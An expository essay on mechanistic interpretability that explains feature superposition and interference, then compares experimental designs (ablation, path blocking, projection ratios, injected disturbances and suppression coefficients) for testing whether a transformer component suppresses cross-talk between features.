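# Experimental designs for testing whether a network component suppresses feature interference

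## Interference between features and what it would mean to suppress it

When a neural network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, some of their representations must overlap. A feature that is present then produces a weak false signal for others that are absent, and this noise is called feature interference. One hypothesis is that some parts of trained networks exist mainly to remove this noise and contribute little else to the task. This is difficult to test because a part that does ordinary work for the task, or one that only reduces its own output, can produce similar experimental results.

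### Features, directions and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into successive lists of numbers called activations. A list of *m* activations is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of *m* dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Much of the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space, so that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view in detail. The assumption does not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions.

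Most of the experiments concern transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function at each position separately. Every layer reads from a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each attention head adds its output separately. It therefore makes sense to remove what a single component (a head, a neuron, an MLP block or a layer) adds and look at what changes.

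The residual stream is narrow for the traffic it carries. By the same paper's estimate, the neurons before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about 100 to 1. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than *m* features must let some directions overlap. This is superposition. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activation vector extends along some readout direction, and with overlapping directions it also picks up part of every other active feature. Shi and colleagues write the reading for feature *i* as a sum of three terms:

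vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

Here h is the activation vector, w a feature's direction, v the direction along which the later layer reads, f the strength of a feature, and ξ whatever the features do not explain. The leading term is the true signal. The sum over the other features is the interference, or cross-talk.

Nobody knows a trained language model's feature directions in advance, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

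### Five features in two dimensions

Five features in a plane can show how cross-talk arises and when a simple filter can remove it. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the points of a pentagon. A feature's reading is the projection of the input onto its arrow. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart. The table gives the readings for three inputs, with every active feature at strength 1.

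| Feature at | Only 0° active | 0° and 72° active | 0° and 144° active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 144° | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Rearranging the arrows would not reduce the total. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the summed squared overlaps of *d* unit vectors in *m* dimensions. For five vectors in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. Anything that removes the false readings therefore has to act after the features have been packed together.

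Interference is easy to suppress when only one feature is active. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both readings of −0.81, and a threshold just above 0.31 removes the other two. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five sparse features into two dimensions and recover them, the features settled into a pentagon, and the networks learned a slightly negative bias (a constant added to each reading before the ReLU) that removed the small positive interference.

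Because the bias subtracts 0.31 from every reading, it also lowers the true one from 1.00 to 0.69 and wipes out any feature that is present but weak. The toy networks partly compensated by changing the lengths of their arrows. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that the problem is worse for features that vary continuously, since a small true value and the leak from a large neighbour look alike.

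When the features at 0 and 144 degrees are active together, the inactive feature at 72 degrees receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. Each active feature reads only 0.19, because the other reduces its reading by 0.81. The threshold therefore removes both active features and keeps the inactive one. Moving the threshold would not help, because the two arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at exactly 72 degrees, which is what the feature at 72 degrees would produce on its own at strength 0.62. A component could distinguish the two cases only with information from outside this vector, such as from another position in the text.

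Neighbouring pairs cause no such problem. With the features at 0 and 72 degrees active, both read 1.31 and every silent feature reads below zero. But half of the ten possible pairs fail, so the threshold works only while activity is sparse. Suppose each feature is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, as in one of the pentagon experiments by Elhage and colleagues. Exactly one feature is active on about 20 percent of inputs, and two or more on about 2 percent. If each feature is active half the time, those figures are 16 and 81 percent. Gurnee and colleagues call it alternating interference when one of two overlapping features is active and the other silent, and simultaneous interference when both are active. For rare features, alternating interference grows in proportion to the rate of activity and simultaneous interference in proportion to its square, which is why they expect simultaneous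 interference to determine whether a network uses superposition.

### Four accounts of what a component does

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what one component of a trained network is for. The interference-suppression hypothesis is that the component removes cross-talk and leaves true feature signals intact. The task-computation hypothesis is that it computes something the task would need even if no features overlapped.

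The threshold in the pentagon is a clean case of suppression, since a network with five dimensions for its five features would not need it. A neuron that activates only when two features are present together is a clean case of task computation. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that could recognise the Eiffel Tower by adding the readings for "Eiffel" and "Tower", subtracting 1, and passing the result through a ReLU, so that it responds only to both words together. The task needs that conjunction however the features are stored, but the subtraction also discards a faint false reading of either word. One neuron can do both jobs, and then the useful question is how much of its effect each hypothesis explains.

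An attention head's weights over the positions it reads must sum to one, so the head has to output something even if the text contains nothing relevant to it. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) calls the ability to output nothing abstention. Trained models compensate for lacking it by putting the unwanted weight on a fixed position, usually the first token, where the vector the head would pick up is small. A head that does this passes on little noise, and so may resemble a filter. Wang distinguishes abstention, which depends on whether the text contains anything relevant to the head's query, from filtering, which depends on the content of what the head reads. A component that lets a head output nothing can therefore reduce noise without detecting cross-talk.

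Wang also argues that a standard head cannot filter in this sense, because its output is a weighted average of the vectors it reads, and averaging carries interference along with the signal. A whole network might still filter, since later neurons can apply a threshold and a head may write the negative of something an earlier layer wrote. Given this argument, anyone who claims that a head suppresses interference should be able to identify the step that distinguishes it from signal.

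The last rival explanation is that the component only adjusts overall scale. Shrinking every output can reduce the error that interference causes without making true and false readings easier to tell apart. In the pentagon example, if the five features vary independently around zero with equal variance, the bounds in Shi and colleagues' survey imply that the best purely linear readout is the ordinary one multiplied by 0.4. This lowers the expected squared error from 7.5 to 3, in units of that variance. But the false reading falls from 0.31 to 0.12 and the true reading from 1.00 to 0.40, so the two are as hard to tell apart as before. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports similar behavior in a trained toy network. With 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, the network scales all active outputs by nearly the same factor, to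 about 0.81 of their correct values, which reduces the leak onto the many silent features.

This response to interference could loosely be called suppression, but it does not meet the definition because the true signal shrinks too. A network may also adjust scale for unrelated reasons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues list managing activation ranges among the things that MLP neurons might do. The same ambiguity affects mechanisms that people design as filters. Wang studies gates that multiply each vector a head reads by a number between 0 and 1, and proves that such a gate is equivalent to redistributing the head's attention and then scaling its whole output. He concedes that measuring loss cannot distinguish the removal of interference from other uses of that scaling.

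### Why a missing effect on loss is weak evidence

The suppression hypothesis tends to come up when a component appears not to lower the training loss, the average error that training minimises. Training has shaped the component's weights and its output may be large, yet the network predicts about as well without it. If it computes nothing that the predictions need, it may have a supporting role, and removing interference between features is an obvious candidate.

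The inference is weak and partly undercuts itself. Interference matters because it increases loss. The toy networks leave features out, or keep them apart, when cross-talk between them would increase the loss more than representing them would reduce it. A component that removes harmful cross-talk should therefore lower the loss on inputs where cross-talk occurs, and taking the component out should raise it. If taking it out doesn't change the loss on any input, then the component removes no cross-talk, the cross-talk it removes was harmless, or another component removes that cross-talk in its absence.

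Experimenters usually average a component's effect over a large body of text, which can hide a large effect on a few tokens. A component that lowers loss by 0.5 nats (the usual unit) on 2 percent of tokens lowers the average by only 0.01 nats. Gurnee and colleagues found such a concentrated effect when they fixed single neurons at zero in the Pythia family of language models. Removing a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text and left other text almost unaffected. The increase per French sequence was 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. That neuron appears to represent a feature the task requires, so a negligible average effect is not evidence against task computation either.

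The same caution applies to attention heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the heads that put most of their weight on the first token had consistently little effect on a standard knowledge test, as expected if those heads were abstaining. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Guo and colleagues, who zeroed three heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time and found that the change in loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the loss there, so if they had tested on Wikipedia alone, they might have concluded that the head did nothing.

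### Three demands on a test

Evidence for suppression has to come from how the component changes feature readings; changes in loss can only supplement it. A test should show that the component reduces cross-talk, preserves true signal, and has no effect when there is no cross-talk.

To show a reduction in cross-talk, the experimenter activates one feature, reads an inactive feature whose direction overlaps with it, and compares the false reading with and without the component. The experimenter must also decide which overlaps to count. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that positive overlap is harmful in the toy models because it produces spurious activations, whereas a ReLU removes a negative reading without causing error when only one feature is active. Some overlap may be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural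 interference, in which a network places related concepts in a shared subspace because their relations matter. A measure that treats all overlap as noise would give a low score to a component that preserved structural overlap, even though erasing that overlap might do harm.

A component spares true signal if the reading of the active feature survives. In the pentagon, an ideal gate would reduce the false reading from 0.31 to 0 and leave the true reading at 1.00. The ReLU with a bias turns them into 0 and 0.69, and multiplication by 0.4 turns them into 0.12 and 0.40. Perfect preservation would be too strict a standard, because the bias also lowers the true reading and some combinations of features are impossible to separate. A workable standard is that false readings fall by a clearly larger percentage than true ones. A component that only adjusts scale and a head that abstains by shrinking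 everything it would have read both fail this standard, because they reduce true and false readings by the same percentage.

The last requirement is a control. If the component exists to remove cross-talk, it should be unnecessary where features do not overlap, for instance in a network with a dimension for every feature. Components with other functions would still be needed there, such as a neuron that detects "Eiffel" together with "Tower", or a mechanism that lets a head output nothing when a text contains nothing relevant to it. An experimenter can retrain the network without overlap and see whether the component still forms, or keep the trained network and choose inputs that produce no cross-talk. In the trained network, the component's benefit should vanish on these clean inputs, but its output may persist. A fixed bias, for example, still subtracts 0.31 from every reading, which only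 weakens the signal when there is no cross-talk to remove. The control is harder to arrange in a language model, because the experimenter has to rely on estimated feature directions even to judge which inputs are clean.

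## Components that cancel what earlier components wrote

Experimenters can sometimes avoid estimating feature directions by using the vector that an earlier component added to the residual stream, which they can observe directly. If a later component adds something close to the negative of that vector, it removes part of what the earlier component wrote, and experimenters can calculate how much from the two vectors. Researchers have found such cancellation in both small and large transformers. This shows that some components remove things from the stream, but what they remove may not be interference.

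### Memory management

A vector that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer subtracts it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues compared the stream's dimensions to computer memory. Because many components share a limited number of dimensions, they suggested that some neurons and heads may free space by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. Their evidence was two patterns in the weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write roughly the negative of the direction they detect. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have value and output matrices whose product has large negative eigenvalues, so they add back part of the current vector with its sign reversed.

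*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency show the first pattern, with input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. A neuron that fires on most text is unlikely to detect anything specific, so it could plausibly be doing general cleanup.

However, the sign of a neuron's weights does not determine what it does on a given input, so finding out what a component removes requires measuring activations. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) examines "depletion" neurons, which reduce the directions they detect. All of those it investigated did so in some contexts, but one acted more like an amplifier when its direction, associated with the word "again", was only weakly present. Elhage and colleagues had earlier noted that the same weights might delete information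 only under certain conditions.

### Erasing heads in a four-layer model

The projection ratio measures how much of one vector is present in another:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Let b be the output of an early component, the writer. If a is the residual stream at some later point, the ratio (a·b)/(b·b) is the share of the writer's output that remains there, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none. If a is the output of a later component, a negative ratio means that component removes that share of the writer's output. Suppose the writer adds (2, 0) and a later component adds (−1.5, 4). The ratio is −0.75, so the later component has removed three quarters of the writer's vector. The cosine between the two vectors is only −0.35, because most of the later component's output points in another direction. A ratio of 0 in the stream does not prove that the information is gone, because another component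 may have copied it to a different direction first.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream. On 300 random samples of the model's training data, it compared the output of every component with the stream at each later stage. Head L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) stood out because the projection ratio of its output rose to about 1 once the head had written, stayed there through layer 1, and fell close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they erased a median of 90.7 percent of it. The middle half of the cases ran from 70 to 113 percent, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

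A negative ratio alone doesn't show that these heads respond to L0H2. The blog version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes L0H2 as resembling a positional head, one whose output depends on a token's position in the text. Such a head writes much the same vector at a given position whatever the prompt. A layer-2 head that also wrote a nearly fixed vector could oppose L0H2's output on every prompt without reading it.

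To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that feed the value matrices of the layer-2 heads. A head's value matrix determines what information it carries from the positions it attends to. They did not change the heads' attention weights, and every other component still received L0H2's output. The projection ratio after layer-2 attention rose from 0.12 in the unmodified run to 0.91, and the median opposition from the individual erasing heads went close to zero. Opposition from a fixed vector would have survived the subtraction. They estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in that layer depends on the blocked path. This is stronger evidence than the dot product because it shows that removing one input to the suspected erasers removes most of their cancelling output.

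The same result limits how these heads could reduce interference. With its attention weights and input normalisation held fixed, a head's value path is linear, so it shrinks true signal and cross-talk along a given direction together, in line with Wang's argument about standard heads. Erasure can still reduce interference as a side effect. In the pentagon, deleting the arrow at 0 degrees removes both its true reading of 1.00 and its false readings on the other four features, which does the network no harm if no later layer needs the deleted feature.

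It is unknown whether GELU-4L benefits in this way. The blog version defines clean-up in four steps and leaves the last, in which later components or the output use the freed direction, for future work. The evidence also comes from only one head in one small model.

Erasure can also mislead experiments on other questions. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component favours each possible next token by applying the model's final output matrix to that component's vector, assuming later components leave the vector unchanged. (A logit is a token's score before it is converted to a probability.) On a prompt about something on the top or bottom shelf of a cupboard, the method showed L0H2 favouring "bottom" over "top". The result was the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text. Over a broader sample, the erasing heads removed about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.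 Attribution therefore assigns large opposite effects to the writer and its erasers when their combined effect is small or, for some pairs of paths, constant.

### Correction between adjacent layers

Cancellation in large models is weaker for any one vector but far more widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) summed each layer's attention and MLP outputs at a given token, then took the cosine between the sums for each pair of layers, averaged over roughly 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, these averages should be zero or positive. For adjacent layers they were typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and as low as −0.4, while layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively correlated. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what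 the earlier one wrote.

Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and the MLPs do most of the cancelling. Chance does not explain the pattern, because when they compared adjacent layers on different tokens, the cosine averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.033. Their cutoff for counting a correction, −0.1, is about three standard deviations below that average.

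That comparison treats the two layers as independent, but each layer reads what the one before it wrote. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the earlier layer's contribution and measured how the next layer's output changed. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it and reducing it weakened the opposition, nearly linearly. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer's output often reversed to point along the missing vector, most clearly in the early layers. A mechanism that only deletes would have had nothing to write in that case, so the reversal looks more like regulation, in which the next layer holds some quantity near a usual level. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate compensating mechanism may be responsible.

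They also asked whether the correction is uniform. For small changes, a layer behaves like a matrix (its Jacobian) that maps a change in input to a change in output. The eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix show how the layer affects a disturbance in each direction. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the disturbance completely, 0 means it leaves the disturbance alone, and a positive value means it reinforces it. The suppression coefficient is the share of an injected disturbance that a component cancels, so an eigenvalue of −1 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.

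In 50 cases with correction, the eigenvalues for the main directions of the earlier layer's output clustered around −1 and around 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, they clustered around 0. The two clusters suggest that the later layer acts selectively, since a layer that only scaled down the earlier layer's output would treat all directions alike. However, Patrawala and colleagues examined only the 50 strongest of 4,096 directions, which together hold a little over 15 percent of that output's variance. A vector pointing in a random direction would have about 10 percent in its top 50.

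Models learn this behavior during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, adjacent layers did not consistently oppose each other 5 percent of the way through training. Opposition began to appear in the middle layers by 21 percent, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. It also developed gradually in two OLMo 2 models. The architecture therefore does not produce the cancellation without learning, but this is weak evidence about its purpose, because features, their uses and the overlaps between them all develop over the same period.

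Patrawala and colleagues favour a hypothesis they call "propose-and-reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, which can gather more context through attention, removes those that do not fit. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next one removes the wrong candidates. Some indirect evidence supports this. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token triggers 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" only 7.6, and tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as digits and dates, tend to trigger more corrections. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context adds roughly one correction per token. But Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test the hypothesis explicitly, and cross-talk might also increase with context if more features are active later in a text.

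Cancellation near the output may have another purpose. Depletion neurons occur mostly in the last few layers, after the layers where adjacent-layer correction is strongest. Lad et al. (2025) propose in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that models end with a stage of "residual calibration", which suppresses irrelevant features to finalize the next-token distribution. These features can be accurate but have no bearing on the next token.

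### Self-repair

The natural next experiment is to ablate a cancelling component and see what goes wrong, but the result is hard to interpret because of self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for the loss of an earlier one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the correct next token's logit falls when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3.

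Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair, in which later components compensate for the lost output, across several model families. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better with the replacement output.

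Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's norm. Removing a head usually reduces that norm, so the division scales up what the remaining components contribute to the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling. Replacing a head's output with zeros can strengthen the rescaling enough to raise the correct logit even when the head was helping, which would make the head look harmful.

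In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help the model answer "Mary" when given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups at the same time does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Ablating one component at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both the name movers and the backups, which do little until the name movers are gone.

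Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Rushing and Nanda distinguish self-repair from what they call downstream breakage, in which later components work worse because of the ablation. This error is especially likely with erasing heads, because ablating them would leave L0H2's vector in the stream at a depth where little of it normally remains. If later layers handled the vector badly because training had not prepared them for it, the loss would rise, and the erasing heads would wrongly appear to compute something the task needs.

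Self-repair and ordinary cancellation may be the same behavior. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a component that seems to compensate for an ablation was already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation only removes what it opposed. They reduced a signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than deleting it, while four language models judged statements true or false. For 68 of 81 downstream directions (mostly single neurons and parts of heads), the contribution to the answer varied almost linearly with the strength of the signal. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

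A permanent counterweight would produce a straight-line response, while a backup that switches on only after a failure would show a threshold. The response that Patrawala and colleagues observed between layers was also nearly linear. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position and chose directions whose weights were already associated with truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights in a whole model could be very different.

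Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the primary components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On the name-mover circuit, this method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best attribution method they tried on the intact model.

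The other remedy is to block a single path, as in the GELU-4L study. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares this with full ablation for retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Selected backup heads increased their contribution when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but not when only the direct path between them was blocked. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model is already predicting, did increase their contribution when the direct path was blocked. Blocking a path can therefore separate a component's response to what it reads directly from compensation through other paths.

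### Four reasons to cancel

If blocking a path shows that a component reads an earlier vector and writes part of its negative, the component might be deleting information the network has already used, rejecting a wrong candidate, correcting an output that was too large, or removing cross-talk. Each of these would produce a negative projection ratio that depends on the path, so telling them apart requires further measurements.

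If the eraser deletes information that has already been used, some component between the writer and the eraser must depend on the vector, so hiding it from those components should hurt the model's predictions. No component after the eraser should depend on it. If the purpose of deletion is to free space, adding the vector back after the eraser should also hurt predictions, mainly when later components write in the same directions. Correction between adjacent layers fits this account poorly, because only one layer can use the information before it starts to disappear.

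If a component cancels a candidate because it is wrong, context should determine whether the cancellation happens. The experimenter can test this by keeping the earlier layer's output fixed and changing the surrounding text so that the wrong candidate becomes right. The component should then stop cancelling that candidate and start cancelling its competitors, which would count as task computation.

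Scale correction should remove the same share from every direction and should depend on the length of the vectors involved. Patrawala and colleagues considered a version of this idea. Most layers normalise their input, so they cannot adjust to the length of the residual stream. They may therefore write too much, and the next layer may trim the excess. The two clusters of eigenvalues are evidence against a uniform trim, and the pattern persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise what each layer writes. An experimenter could test the idea more directly by changing the length of the earlier output but not its direction, holding the normalisation factors fixed, and measuring whether true and false readings fall by the same percentage.

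Cross-talk is a reading on a feature that no layer wrote, unlike a wrong candidate, which an earlier layer wrote along the candidate's own direction. To detect the removal of cross-talk, the experimenter needs the feature directions to compare true and false readings.

Checking a single false reading would not be enough. With only the feature at 0 degrees active in the pentagon, a component could subtract 0.31 along the arrow at 72 degrees and bring that feature's false reading to zero. The true reading would fall only from 1.00 to 0.90, so the component would appear to work. But the false reading at 288 degrees would rise from 0.31 to 0.56, because the vector has turned towards it.

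## Injecting a disturbance along a feature direction and measuring what survives

An experimenter can create a false reading on purpose rather than wait for cross-talk to cause one. While the network processes a text that lacks a certain feature, they add a small vector along that feature's direction to the residual stream. They then measure how much of the added vector later components remove. Because they chose its size, they know how much a filter would have to remove.

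### The suppression coefficient

The experimenter chooses the disturbance's direction and size, and the network site and token position at which to add it. The best site for testing one component is the residual stream immediately before it, because if the disturbance were added earlier, other components could remove part of it first. The last token is a convenient position because there are no later tokens for the disturbance to affect. The experimenter runs the network with and without the added vector, records the component's output and a late layer's activations in both runs, and repeats the comparison over many sizes and texts.

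Let d be a direction of length 1, ε the size of the injection, x the residual stream before it, and b(x) the component's output. The suppression coefficient is

S = −d · [b(x + εd) − b(x)] / ε

Suppose the experimenter injects 0.3 and the component's output along d changes by −0.24. The coefficient is 0.8, and 0.06 of the disturbance remains in the stream. The formula uses the change in output because a component may write along d for unrelated reasons. If its output along d were −0.24 both with and without the injection, its coefficient would be 0 because it did not respond to the disturbance, even though it appears to cancel most of it. A coefficient above 1 means the component overcorrects, and a negative one means it amplifies the disturbance.

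For very small injections, the coefficient equals −dᵀJd, where J is the component's Jacobian. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that about 3,000 of a layer's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the layer opposes small disturbances in about three quarters of the corresponding directions. A positive coefficient along a feature direction may therefore not be unusual.

The experimenter therefore needs the coefficient for a disturbance of the same size along a random direction, and the coefficient for the same feature when it is truly present. To measure the second, they can compare matched texts with and without the feature, and divide the change in the component's output along d by the change in the stream along d. The table gives invented coefficients for five kinds of component.

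| What the component does | Injected false reading | Random direction | True feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes false readings of this feature | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Removes any weak disturbance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Shrinks everything it reads | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deletes this feature after use | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Writes the same vector on every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the components in the top two rows reduce the false reading and preserve the true one. The high coefficient for random directions in the second row is consistent with suppression, because a random vector produces weak readings on many features at once, and a mechanism that removes weak readings should remove those too. The difference between the injected reading and the true feature rules out a component that only adjusts scale.

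That difference can still mislead, because the stream would also contain a small vector along d if the feature were weakly present. A component that removes features that don't fit the context would cancel the injected feature and spare the real one, giving the same numbers as the top row. To distinguish such a component from an interference filter, the experimenter can inject the direction of a neighbouring feature and measure the leak along d. In the pentagon, adding the arrow at 0 degrees at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 at 72 degrees. A filter should remove the 0.31 and keep most of the reading at 0 degrees, whereas a component that removes features that don't fit the context should remove the injected neighbour.

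Repeating the measurement at several sizes helps to identify the mechanism. A component that treated an isolated reading as the pentagon's bias and ReLU do would remove all of a reading of 0.3, for a coefficient of 1. It would subtract only 0.31 from larger readings, so the coefficient would fall to 0.31 at size 1 and 0.16 at size 2. A component that multiplied every reading by 0.4 would have a coefficient of 0.6 at all sizes. Patrawala and colleagues report that the correction between adjacent layers starts to weaken when the earlier layer's output is more than doubled. This suggests that the correction has a limited range, although they scaled the layer's entire output and not a single feature.

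A falling coefficient does not show whether the component can tell a weak but real feature from an injected one. To test this, the experimenter has to find texts in which the feature naturally occurs at about the strength of the injection. A fixed threshold would remove the feature in those texts too.

### Where the directions come from

The coefficient is only as reliable as the estimate of the direction d. In toy models, experimenters build the features into the data, so they know which ones are present in every input and can often read the learned directions from the weights. This removes most of the doubt about d, but a language model may not behave the same way.

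An image classifier's last layer scores each class by projecting the activation vector onto that class's readout vector, which is a row of the layer's weight matrix. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) inserted a narrow layer just before this step, with as few as 20 dimensions for 100 classes, so the readout vectors had to overlap. An experimenter can calculate every overlap from the weights, without the approximation error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

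To check that these overlaps matter, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task in which the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could recompute it after any change to the input. They searched for small changes that made the network choose a wrong class, and compared them with the most effective changes predicted from the readout vectors. The cosine similarity between the found and predicted changes was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30.

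Readout vectors have a narrower use in testing a component because they describe what the last layer reads, and earlier layers may use other directions. Also, if the narrow layer feeds straight into the last one, no component sits between them to remove the interference, so the experimenter would have to add one or move the narrow layer earlier in the network.

A common way to estimate a feature direction in a language model is to contrast prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, took at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between their activations. When they pushed Gemma-2-9B's activations towards the low end of a wealth direction, the model continued a neutral sentence with a story about poverty. They caution that this effect does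 not establish that the direction is one of the model's features. The average also includes anything else that differs consistently between the two sets of prompts, and a contrast between "he" and "she" may combine one feature with the negative of another.

SAEs supply thousands of directions without any labelled prompts. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, which the SAE adds when it rebuilds an activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, injected decoder vectors of features that were inactive in the text. Directions from every SAE they tried changed the model's predictions more than uniformly random directions did. When the comparison was with random directions that had realistic statistics, the result depended on the type of SAE and on how many features it used per token, and SAEs that used fewer features had a stronger effect. Directions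 from SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions were no more effective than those from ordinary SAEs.

Experiments with artificial activations give another reason to doubt decoder vectors. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) took the SAE features active in a real text and swapped each for another that is active about equally often, at the same strength. GPT-2 was more sensitive to small disturbances around these artificial activations than around real ones. Also preserving the angles between the strongest feature and the others narrowed the gap but did not close it. The SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to the difference. The decoder vectors may be wrong, or they may be right but combined in ways that no text produces. In either case, a low suppression coefficient along a decoder vector could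 reflect a poor choice of direction.

### Controls

A random direction is a fair comparison only if it resembles the feature direction in everything except being a feature. At minimum, the two vectors must have the same length. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a uniformly random vector may lie mostly along directions the network is unlikely to respond to. Experimenters can correct for this by drawing random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that the difference between two such activations changed the predictions more than a uniformly random vector of the same length.

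Even a matched normal distribution lacks the finer structure of real activations. For their strictest control, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between 30 random pairs of real activations. They built their contrastive directions the same way, but the texts in the random pairs have no concept in common. If a component cancels both kinds of direction equally well, its response does not depend on the concept.

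Most transformer layers normalise what they read, so an injection that lengthens the stream shrinks every other reading. An injection at right angles to a stream of length 10 shrinks the other readings by less than 0.1 percent if its length is 0.3, but by 29 percent if it is as long as the stream. A component that reads less will usually write less, and the experimenter could mistake this for a response to the disturbance.

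Many experimenters keep the length constant by rotating the activation instead:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

Here a is the original activation, u is a unit vector orthogonal to a, and α is the angle of rotation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, preferred rotation to straight addition because adding very long vectors to the activation pushed some models' layers towards adding the same vector whatever the input. The suppression coefficient would then approach zero even for a layer that cancels disturbances of ordinary size.

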